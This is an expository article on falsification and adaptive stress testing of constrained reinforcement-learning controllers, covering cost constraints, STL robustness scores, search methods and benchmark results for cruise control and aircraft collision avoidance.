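# Adaptive stress testing and falsification of constrained reinforcement-learning policies

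## Constrained policies and the search for violations

Falsification and adaptive stress testing search a simulator for conditions under which an automatic controller fails. Engineers apply them to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, self-driving cars and robots. Some of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit on unsafe behaviour. A constrained controller may keep within its limit in ordinary simulation but break it when wind, sensor errors or other traffic make conditions harder. Whether a search has found a violation depends on how the limit is defined, and the usual definition is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests.

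### The constrained Markov decision process

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software tool for testing learned controllers, uses the example of a spaceship landing on a planet. At each step, the controller receives the ship's position, angle and rate of turn, and whether its legs touch the ground. The controller then fires the main engine, fires a side thruster or does nothing. It earns reward for landing in the target area.

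The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution of starting states, and a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the ship got there.) The controller is a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability of choosing each action in each state. One run of the policy from start to finish, or episode, yields a total reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

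$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi), \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big].$$

A reward for landing can produce a dangerous lander. Gross and colleagues mention a reward that puts too much weight on speed, so that the ship hits the ground hard. The designer could subtract a penalty for hard landings, but would then have to guess how large to make it. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost $c_t \ge 0$ for unsafe steps and a cost threshold $d$:

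$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

A policy that comes out of training on this problem is a constrained policy. For a sense of scale, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, work with a common suite of simulated robots in which a walking robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it breaks a speed limit. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps and their threshold is 25, so the robot may speed on 25 steps per run, on average. (Many papers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that later costs count for less. Plain totals are easier to reason about.)

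A popular way to train such a policy is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updating $\lambda$ by the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $J_C$ is the average cost, $d$ is the threshold and $\eta$ is a small step size. When the average cost is above the threshold, $\lambda$ rises and the policy becomes more careful. When it is below, $\lambda$ falls again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls $\lambda$ "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the alternation can oscillate.

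This procedure does not guarantee a final cost at or below $d$. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the final cost in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the update rule above finished at an average cost of 9.1 over ten training runs. A more elaborate rule, meant to damp the oscillation, finished at 27.5, though they tried only one setting of its parameters. A tester's first job is therefore to run the policy many times under ordinary conditions and check whether it meets its threshold.

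Even a policy that meets the cost constraint may spread its cost over runs in an undesirable way. The Lagrange multiplier responds only to the average overrun. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same update, however differently they spread that cost.

### Average cost, every run, and the chance of failure

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety limit, three of which matter most to a tester. Here, $C$ is the total cost of a run.

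- Limit on average cost: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. This is the constraint in the formula above.
- Limit on every run: $\mathbb{P}(C \le d) = 1$. Runs above the threshold must have probability zero.
- Limit on the failure probability: $\mathbb{P}(\text{the run ever enters an unsafe state}) \le \delta$. How long the run stays there makes no difference.

Suppose a constraint limits a policy's average cost per episode to 2, and the policy incurs a cost of 10 in one episode in ten and 0 in the rest. Its average cost is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, so it satisfies the constraint. If a search finds an episode with a cost of 10, that episode does not show a violation, even though its cost is five times the threshold, because the constraint applies only to the average. The same episode would prove a violation if the constraint limited the cost of every episode to 2. If the constraint instead limited the probability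 of a cost-10 episode to 5 per cent, the policy would violate it, but one episode would not prove this. The tester would have to show that such episodes occur more than 5 per cent of the time.

To show that a policy violates the average-cost constraint, a tester needs evidence of how often high-cost episodes occur. Costs are never negative, so if episodes costing at least $k$ make up a share $q$ of all episodes, the average is at least $qk$. With $k = 10$ and a threshold of 2, the tester must show that more than one episode in five costs at least 10. A newly found kind of episode that occurs only once in a thousand runs would have to cost more than about 1,000 to raise this policy's average from 1 to above 2.

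A more direct check is to sample episodes at random from normal operation instead of searching for violations. A hundred such episodes would give this policy an average of about 1, with a standard error of 0.3, well under the threshold. If three in ten episodes were actually bad, a hundred episodes would average about 3, with a standard error of a little under 0.5, which would suggest that the policy violates the constraint.

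A search can also refute the claim that a policy is robust to conditions outside its training distribution. The training constraint limits the policy's average cost only over the starting states and disturbances in that distribution, so a policy whose average cost rises to 4 in a steady crosswind has not violated it. The increase shows instead that the policy's good behaviour does not carry over to crosswinds. This may well be a more useful finding than a constraint violation, but it refutes a claim of robustness only if someone has made one.

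Real policies can be lopsided like the invented one, though less extremely. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated policies from constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that builds the cost limit into each policy update, on a navigation task with a cost threshold of 25. The average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and the policies also earned little reward. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found one way this happens. On a simulated double pendulum, both CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to keep costs low from others. The average cost met the limit, but a tester who knew the bad starting positions could pick them and see mostly over-budget runs, because the pendulum's physics involved no chance.

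A limit on the cost of every run implies a limit on the average cost with the same threshold, but the reverse does not hold. If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, the probability of ever entering one is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that a limit on average cost can substitute for a limit on the failure probability. For example, an average cost below 0.01 guarantees a failure probability below 1 per cent. An average cost below 25 gives no useful guarantee, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

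Requiring safety on every run has two drawbacks. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter limits usually lower the reward. There may also be no policy that satisfies the limit if, for example, wind strength follows a bell curve, because then no gust is strictly impossible.

### What a search looks for and what it controls

Engineers can sometimes prove properties of a small neural network from its weights, but generally not of a large one. The usual alternative is to treat the policy as a black box. The tester sets the conditions, runs the simulator and watches what happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks.

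In all of these methods, the policy under test stays fixed. The search chooses a sequence of disturbances $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, and the simulator turns it into a run $f(x)$. A disturbance model $p(x)$ describes how likely each sequence is in normal operation. This model comes from expert judgement or recorded data. The failure event $F$ is the set of simulator states that count as failure, such as a collision.

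- Falsification: find any $x$ for which $f(x)$ reaches $F$.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: find $\arg\max_x p(x)$ among the $x$ for which $f(x)$ reaches $F$.
- Failure-probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \text{ reaches } F\}\big]$, where the bracket is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other.

Falsification needs no disturbance model, so it is the easiest task to set up, but the failure it finds may depend on a very unlikely disturbance, such as a hurricane. Adaptive stress testing belongs to the second task, finding the most likely failure, and uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts the same framing for systems at sea. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues), which shares some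 authors with the survey, treats falsification and failure-probability estimation within one framework.

A constrained policy has a cost and a threshold but no defined failure event, so the tester has to choose one, such as a collision, a run whose total cost passes some figure, or the breach of a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. If the failure event for the cost-10 policy is an episode that costs 10, falsification returns one such episode. Most-likely-failure analysis returns the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to one. Estimation returns the probability of such an episode, 0.1. Only this probability can be used to check the average-cost constraint, after the tester multiplies it by the cost.

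Random sampling takes an average of ten runs to find a failure when one run in ten fails, and a million runs when one in a million fails. Corso and colleagues observe that validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare. Trying every possible sequence of disturbances is also impractical, since five possible wind strengths at each of 100 steps give about $10^{70}$ sequences. Researchers are therefore interested in searches that use earlier runs to decide where to look next.

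Results also depend on what the search may control, which varies between studies. In the spaceship example of Gross and colleagues, the search may control the starting altitude and fuel, the gravity or wind, or the altimeter reading; their tool also handles simulations with several agents. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather. Each kind of control can produce worthless failures in its own way. A ship that starts too low with an empty tank will crash under any controller. A driver who is free to swerve into the car under test can hit it however well that car drives, so one study in the survey of Corso and colleagues penalised disturbances that broke a set of rules, which kept the adversarial drivers to traffic law. When the search controls observations, the ship's position does not change, but the policy receives a reading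 that is too high and fires the engine too late.

### Three meanings of "cheap"

Testers worry most about failures that are likely under the disturbance model, that take only a small change to cause, or that the search can find in few simulator runs. The usual measure of the size of a change comes from work on observation attacks. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) keep the altered observation $\tilde{s}$ within a distance $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, of the true observation $s$ at every step, so that $\lVert \tilde{s} - s \rVert \le \epsilon$.

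These meanings can rank the same failures in opposite orders. Suppose a landing takes 100 steps, and the altimeter's errors at each step are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Suppose also that the ship crashes in two cases. In one, a single reading at a critical moment is 4 metres too high and the rest are exact. In the other, all 100 readings are 1 metre too high.

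The logarithm of the probability density falls by half the sum of the squared errors, which is 8 for the single spike and 50 for the steady bias. This makes the spike more likely by a factor of $e^{42}$, or about $10^{18}$. But the bias's largest change is only a quarter of the spike's, and a perturbation budget of 1 metre allows the bias but not the spike.

Which failure takes fewer simulator runs to find depends on the search method. Random sampling will produce the spike, an error of 4 metres or more at the critical step, about once in 30,000 runs. It will produce the steady bias, 100 errors of at least 1 metre in the same direction, about once in $10^{80}$ runs, which in practice means never. A search that measures how close each run came to a crash may find the steady bias more easily than the spike. It can build up the bias gradually if each further biased reading makes the landing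 a little harder, but it may get no sign of the spike until it happens on the right step.

Likelihood is the meaning that matters for ordinary wear and weather, and the only one of the three that enters into an average-cost constraint. It is not relevant to deliberate tampering with an altimeter, because a saboteur does not draw errors from a normal distribution and may choose a small, steady bias that escapes notice. Gross and colleagues treat random noise as a special case of attack because both expose a policy's sensitivity to particular inputs. This describes the weakness fairly but leaves out how often those inputs occur. The number of simulator runs needed to find a failure depends on the search algorithm as well as the policy, so a failure that one algorithm finds in 50 runs may take another 50,000 on the same policy.

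## Turning a constraint into a score that a search can follow

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. Suppose a tester requires the gap to stay above 5 metres, simulates a thousand ways for the lead car to drive, and finds no violation. The smallest gap may have been 40 metres in one run and 5.1 metres in another, but if the simulator reports only "pass" or "fail", the tester cannot tell which run came closer to failing, and the next thousand runs will be guesses too. If the simulator also reports the smallest gap, the tester can make small changes to the 5.1-metre run and see whether the gap shrinks further.

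The cost signal of a constrained policy often has the same defect. For example, the walking robot with a speed limit has a total cost of zero whether it stands still or walks just below the limit. A search for runs that break the limit therefore works better if it scores the robot's speed instead of its cost.

### Robustness values

Engineers often write requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. A basic STL statement compares a quantity with a number, as in "gap > 5". Operators such as "and", "always" and "eventually" combine basic statements into longer ones. Every statement $\varphi$ has a robustness value $\rho$, which is positive if the run satisfies the statement and negative if the run breaks it. The rules are short:

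- Basic statement: $\rho(\text{gap} > 5)$ at time $t$ is $\text{gap}(t) - 5$.
- And: $\rho(\varphi_1 \text{ and } \varphi_2) = \min(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2))$. "Or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign.
- Always: $\rho(\text{always } \varphi)$ is the lowest value of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the time window.
- Eventually: $\rho(\text{eventually } \varphi)$ is the highest value of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the time window.

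For "the gap always exceeds 5 m", a run with a smallest gap of 7.2 metres scores $7.2 - 5 = +2.2$. A run with a smallest gap of 4.6 metres scores $-0.4$ and is a counterexample. (For a simple collision, this margin is essentially the miss distance that adaptive stress testing uses in its reward.)

The operators can also be nested. "The gap must never stay at 10 metres or less for three seconds continuously" becomes "always, eventually within 3 seconds, gap > 10". To score a run, a program finds the largest gap in each three-second window, then takes the smallest of those values. If the result is 11 metres, the run scores +1, even if the gap briefly fell to 6 metres.

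A requirement's time window can determine whether a run counts as a violation. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle at first and none later, the car peaks at 119.6 inside the window and scores +0.42, even though it passes 120 shortly after the window ends. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second and scores −0.21.

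"Always" scores a run only by its worst moment, so a run that reaches 7.2 metres once scores the same as one that stays there for a minute. A small change in the input can also move the worst moment to a different part of the run, which creates kinks in the score. Because of these kinks, and because a black-box simulator provides no gradient, most searches use methods that need only the score.

### When the score points the wrong way

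Suppose the requirement is that the gap always exceeds 5 metres and the speed always stays below 35 metres per second. The rule for "and" takes the smaller of the two margins, although one is in metres and the other in metres per second. Two runs show the effect:

| | Smallest gap | Top speed | Margins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 25 m | 33 m/s | 20 and 2 | 2 |
| Run B | 8 m | 32 m/s | 3 and 3 | 3 |

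A search that minimises the score ranks run A first and looks for ways to make the car go faster. If the controller never drives above 33 metres per second, this effort is wasted, and the search does not pursue run B, which was 3 metres from a violation. With speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margins become 7.2 and 10.8, so run A scores 7.2, run B still scores 3, and the ranking reverses. The choice of units cannot change the sign of a score, so any counterexample is still genuine, but it can determine whether the search finds one.

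Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. A violation needs high revolutions and low speed at the same time, so the score is the larger of $4000 - \text{rpm}$ and $\text{speed} - 20$. At 2,500 revolutions and a speed of 60, these margins are 1,500 and 40, so the speed could fall almost to 20 without changing the score.

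If "and" joins two requirements, the tester can search for a violation of each one separately, because either is enough. This does not work for "if the engine is fast, the car must be fast", which is violated only when the engine is fast and the car is not. Dividing each quantity by its range would put the two on a common scale, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the range in advance. Zhang and colleagues treat the two parts of the requirement as slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm repeatedly picks one part and tries to lower its score, favouring the part on which recent attempts made more progress relative to that part's own scale. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on this method.

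Some scores give a search no more direction than a pass-or-fail result. A car's gear takes only a few values, so a requirement about gear changes produces a score that stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, until the requirement suddenly fails. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), a comparison of search tools, leaves out a pacemaker benchmark for this reason, describing the benchmark's robustness value as discrete, with only a few possible levels.

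### The falsification loop

Falsification becomes a minimisation problem once each run has a score. Write $x_0$ for the initial conditions, $u$ for the input signal over time and $M(x_0, u)$ for the resulting run. The search looks for

$$\min_{x_0,\,u} \; \rho\big(\varphi, M(x_0, u)\big)$$

and can stop at the first negative value. For the cruise controller, the loop has four steps:

1. Describe a run by a short list of numbers, such as the starting gap, the two starting speeds and the lead car's acceleration at ten evenly spaced moments. The simulator fills in the acceleration between those moments.
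2. Run the simulation with the policy under test unchanged.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
4. If it is negative, save the run as a counterexample. Otherwise, use the lists and scores so far to choose a new list, and return to step 2 until the budget of simulations runs out.

Optimisers choose the new list in different ways. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of lists from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth or so, and fits a new distribution to them. Suppose the lead car brakes at about 2 metres per second squared in the first batch, with some spread, and at an average of 3.4 in the ten lowest-scoring runs out of a hundred. The next batch then centres on 3.4. After several rounds, most samples involve dangerous driving, but the method may settle on a pattern that narrowly avoids a crash and miss a different pattern that causes one.

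Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far. The model predicts the score of any untried list and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The optimiser then simulates a list with a low predicted score, high uncertainty or some of both, and updates the model. This takes more calculation between runs than the cross-entropy method does, but the extra calculation is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours.

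The form of the input signal can matter as much as the optimiser. The yearly ARCH competition for falsification tools includes the requirement that a car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for random search under two input formats. When the entrants chose the format of the throttle and brake inputs, random search found a violation in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. With inputs that stay constant and then jump, it succeeded in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average. Sudden jumps in the pedal inputs presumably make the gearbox shift back and forth.

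### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

Optimisers like these treat a run as a single trial, choosing the whole list of disturbances beforehand and receiving one score at the end. A searcher trained by reinforcement learning instead observes the state of the simulation at each step and chooses the next disturbance. If the lead car's braking at second 12 brings the follower within 8 metres, the searcher can use that information to choose what the lead car does at second 13. What it learns there also applies to any other run that reaches a similar state. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this procedure, in which an agent extends the input signal one time step at a time.

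Corso and colleagues see the main advantage of reinforcement learning in long runs, because the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with their length, while a policy needs only a rule for each state. Reinforcement learning can also handle random simulators. But it usually needs access to the simulator's state, its training can be fragile, and it may need many more simulations than an optimiser.

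The reward is harder to design than the optimiser's score, because the robustness value of a whole run is known only at the end. If the agent receives no reward until then, it must learn which of several hundred actions mattered. CRLFal, a newer tool, rewards the agent at every step according to how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

Optimisers and reinforcement learning also produce different outputs. An optimiser returns a fixed sequence of disturbances, which may no longer cause a failure if the follower starts 2 metres further back. Reinforcement learning returns a policy that reacts to the follower, and this policy can sometimes make a modified controller fail without being retrained.

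### Rules for the adversary

Unless the adversary's behaviour is restricted, a search can find failures that no controller could avoid. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* that if the lead car may drive backwards on a motorway, no cruise controller can be safe, and finding a crash is trivial. In their lane-change test, the adversary also has to be ahead of the other car when it merges, so it can't ram that car from the side.

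Numerical bounds are the simplest remedy. *ARC* (2021), a study of car-following policies, keeps the lead car's speed between 12 and 30 metres per second and its acceleration between −6 and +2 metres per second squared, to try to make every collision avoidable. The starting gap must also be large enough. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and brake equally hard, but the follower reacts half a second late, it travels 15 metres further than the lead car before stopping. With a starting gap of 10 metres, it will hit the lead car even if that delay is its only fault.

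Qin and colleagues write the adversary's rules in STL and rank them by priority. If the adversary obeys all of them, its reward at the end of the run is the amount by which the car under test broke its own requirement. Otherwise, it receives a penalty for the most important rule it broke and for every rule ranked below that one, so it cannot make up for running a red light by keeping to the speed limit. This avoids some hand-tuning of the reward, but someone still has to think of the rules. A missing rule will usually show up as an absurd counterexample, and the tester can then add the rule and search again.

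Rules can also describe a realistic attacker. *D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) puts a malicious driver at the head of a line of cars with adaptive cruise control. The driver may not reverse and must make two of the other cars crash while keeping a safe distance from the car behind. In temporal logic, the driver's goal is "eventually, some gap between the other cars is too small, and always, the attacker's own gap is large enough". Because the formula describes the attacker's success, the search here tries to raise the robustness value above zero. Both parts of the formula are measured in metres, which avoids the scale problem.

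### Tests on adaptive cruise control

Qin and colleagues trained a lead car in a driving simulator to make a following car violate a minimum distance of 4.7 metres between front bumpers, or about one car length. The lead car had to keep moving forward and stay within the speed limit. At each step, it observed the gap and both speeds and chose one of three accelerations. One learning method, which stored its estimates in a table, caused a violation in 55.8 per cent of episodes after an average of 4.8 hours. The other, which used a neural network, reached 54.8 per cent in 1.9 hours.

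In the lane-change test, 71 per cent of episodes ended in a collision after 106 episodes of training, and 76 per cent after 371. The driving tests had no random baseline, so it is hard to say how much learning contributed to these collision rates. The small gain from the extra training suggests that the lane-change controller was already easy to defeat.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues studied how much freedom to give the attacker. In their earlier work, the malicious driver followed a fixed pattern, such as a wave of acceleration and braking, and the search adjusted only its frequency and size. In the newer version, the search chooses the throttle or brake at every moment. This makes the search space much larger, but it found attacks that the fixed patterns had excluded.

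Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) added steering in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. They tested cruise control combined with a standard lane-changing model, in a single-lane line of cars and on a multi-lane highway. The attacker again had to make other cars crash while staying safe itself. The researchers compared the cross-entropy method, which filled in a template of driving behaviour, with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that controlled the throttle and steering directly from simulated laser-scanner readings. The table gives averages over four repetitions with 1,000 samples each, and its last row is derived from the other two.

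| | Single lane: cross-entropy | Single lane: reinforcement learning | Multi-lane: cross-entropy | Multi-lane: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per counterexample | 7 | 70 | 19 | 47 |

Reinforcement learning found about a third more counterexamples than the cross-entropy method on the multi-lane highway, where steering matters, but far fewer in the single lane. Its simulations were slower, so the cross-entropy method found more per hour in both settings. The methods differed both in how they searched and in what driving they could produce, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. A good template may explain much of the cross-entropy method's lead in the single lane.

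Chang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning finds more realistic counterexamples. They measured realism by how far the attacker's driving departed from an ordinary driver's. The departure was smaller for reinforcement learning in both settings (0.88 against 1.07 in the single lane, and 0.009 against 0.087 on the highway), but the differences are well within the variation between repetitions. The evidence on variety is mixed. On the highway, reinforcement learning spread its counterexamples more evenly by one measure, and the cross-entropy method did so by the other.

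Their reward function may have hindered the attacker's learning. During a run, it rewarded the attacker for moving forward and driving fast. The robustness value affected the reward only at the end, as success or failure, so the attacker got no credit for nearly causing a crash.

The cruise controllers in these three projects were hand-written rules, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. Because the search methods treat a controller as a black box, they would work the same way on a trained policy, but the success rates are weak evidence of how often such a policy would fail. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies falsification to learned braking and cruise-control policies and uses the counterexamples in training.

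### Results from the falsification competition

The ARCH competition allows a broader comparison. Each tool makes ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt, and random search serves as a baseline. Eight tools took part in 2026, including CRLFal, whose developers limited it to 100 simulations. Here are some of its results with fixed-format inputs, from Khandait and colleagues. Averages cover successful attempts only.

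| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, average 31 simulations |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 of 10, average 19 | 10 of 10, average 21 |
| Car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 10 of 10, average 21 | 10 of 10, average 41 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 of 10, average 472 | 10 of 10, average 53 |
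| In a line of five cars, the last gap keeps returning to at least 8 for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10, average 44 |

Reinforcement learning helped most where random search struggled, and took twice as long on the gear requirement. Its success within 100 simulations weakens the older objection that it needs too many simulations, at least when the agent gets a useful reward at every step. Random search is a stronger baseline than it may seem. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* dropped every competition benchmark that random search could usually falsify within 75 simulations. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others.

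Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recently used a large language model to choose each new input, giving it the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the scores of recent runs. It matched or beat the best tools from the 2025 competition on 14 of 21 requirements. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in every attempt. Much of this performance came from the names. In a separate test on the 120 speed limit, a smaller model needed an average of 25 simulations to find a violation when given only numbered inputs, and 1.4 when also given the requirement and words such as "throttle" and "brake".

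Knowing that throttle makes a car go faster is less useful when a failure comes from a quirk of the controller. On a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet, the language model found a violation of one requirement on its first simulation every time, although random search never did. On another requirement, random search succeeded in all ten attempts, after 39 simulations on average, while the language model succeeded in only one of ten, with a limit of 100 simulations per attempt.

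## How adaptive stress testing finds the likeliest failure

Hand-written rules can bar an adversary from causing crashes that no controller could avoid, for example by swerving across the centre line at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) allows the swerve but lowers the adversary's reward for each disturbance, with larger reductions for less likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

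### The objective and the reward

The objective is that of most-likely-failure analysis, with the probability of a run written as a product over its steps:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in } F.$$

Here $s_t$ is the simulator's state at step $t$ and $p$ is the disturbance model. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the state, each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. This assumption fails if an altimeter reads 1 metre too high throughout a landing, because a model with independent errors treats that single fault as a hundred separate, unlikely errors. The tester can avoid this by making the bias one disturbance, drawn once at the start.

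Lee and colleagues turn the objective into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in } F \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, which in the aircraft tests was the separation between two aircraft at their closest point. The failure event in those tests was a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

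The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, while the probability of a run is a product. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.001. Their logarithms, −2.3 and −4.6, add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. Lee and colleagues also do not discount later rewards, since discounting would penalise a late disturbance less than an equally unlikely early one.

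The search uses miss distance as a guide until it finds a failure, but it ranks failures only by likelihood. It receives the same bonus for a head-on collision as for two aircraft passing 400 feet apart at the same height.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose one run ends in failure with a log-likelihood of −50, and another has a log-likelihood of −5 but misses failure by 1. Their totals are $R_E - 50$ and $-5 - 1 = -6$, so the failing run has the higher total only if the bonus $R_E$ exceeds 44. The algorithm returns the run with the highest total whether or not it contains a failure, so with a bonus of 40 it would return the near miss even after finding the failure.

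According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the bonus is "generally set to 0". That can work if the miss distance is large in the chosen units. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision are at least 100 feet apart. One failure that Lee and colleagues found has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is a log-likelihood of about −40. If the search measures distance in feet, this failure scores higher than any run without a failure whose log-likelihood is below +60, even with no bonus. In nautical miles, 100 feet is 0.016, so a run with that miss distance and a log-likelihood of −39 would score higher than the failure.

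The derivation in Lee and colleagues' paper obscures this condition. Its last step replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of the probabilities but leaves the bonus and the miss distance unchanged. The two expressions are not equal and can rank runs differently. With the product, the failure in the example scores $R_E + e^{-50}$ and the near miss scores $e^{-5} - 1$, or about −0.99, so the failure would score higher even with no bonus. The mistake doesn't change the ranking among failures, because they all receive the same bonus and the logarithm increases with the probability. The failure with the highest total is therefore still the most likely one.

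Later versions use a penalty instead of a bonus. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give a failure 0 and any other completed run $-\alpha - \beta f$, where $\alpha$ is a large number and $f$ is an optional measure such as the final distance between a car and a pedestrian. Only the difference between failing and missing matters, so a penalty of $\alpha$ does the same job as a bonus of $\alpha$. (For the car example, the paper sets $\alpha$ to −100,000 in a formula that already has a minus sign. Taken literally, this rewards the searcher for missing, so anyone who copies the formula should check the sign.)

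In their survey, Corso and colleagues give a score that needs no such constant. It ranks runs that don't fail by miss distance, and runs that fail by probability alone. An optimiser that scores whole runs can use this score, but reinforcement learning normally needs a reward at each step, which the score does not provide.

When the searcher chooses its disturbances partly at random, a very large penalty for failing to cause a crash makes training favour dependable crashes over likelier ones. With a penalty of 100,000, a searcher that fails in one run in a thousand loses 100 points on average, but it would gain only 40 by raising the log-likelihood of its crashes from −50 to −10. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which tests a commercial driving planner, found the opposite problem. A small reward weight made the disturbances more probable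 but produced fewer failures, with results closer to those of random sampling.

### Tree search with random seeds

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Letting a search set every gust and pilot command directly would also have meant rewriting a large simulator, which they wanted to avoid. They solved both problems by controlling the simulator's random numbers.

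A random-number generator produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same integers, called the seed. At each step, the searcher chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. The simulator has to support only three commands: reset, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. After each step, it returns the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

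The same seeds in the same order always reproduce the same run, so the list of seeds so far can stand in for the hidden state. This works only if the seeds control all the randomness in the run, including the random choices of action that many trained policies make. For those policies, the tester also has to decide whether an unlucky action by the policy counts towards the likelihood of the run.

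The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices and evaluates them by random simulation. Each branch is a seed, and each node is the list of seeds that leads to it. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Replay: reset the simulator and follow the tree from its root, applying one seed per step. The simulator can't jump to a saved state, so every iteration starts from the beginning.
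2. Progressive widening: at a node with $N$ visits, draw a new random seed if the search has tried fewer than $kN^{a}$ seeds there, where $k$ and $a$ are settings.
3. Selection: otherwise, choose the seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$. $Q$ is the average total reward from this point on in earlier runs that used the seed, $n$ is the number of those runs, and $c$ controls how much the search explores.
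4. Rollout: on reaching a node that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
5. Update: use the rewards from this run to adjust $Q$ for each seed chosen within the tree, and save the run if its total is the best so far.

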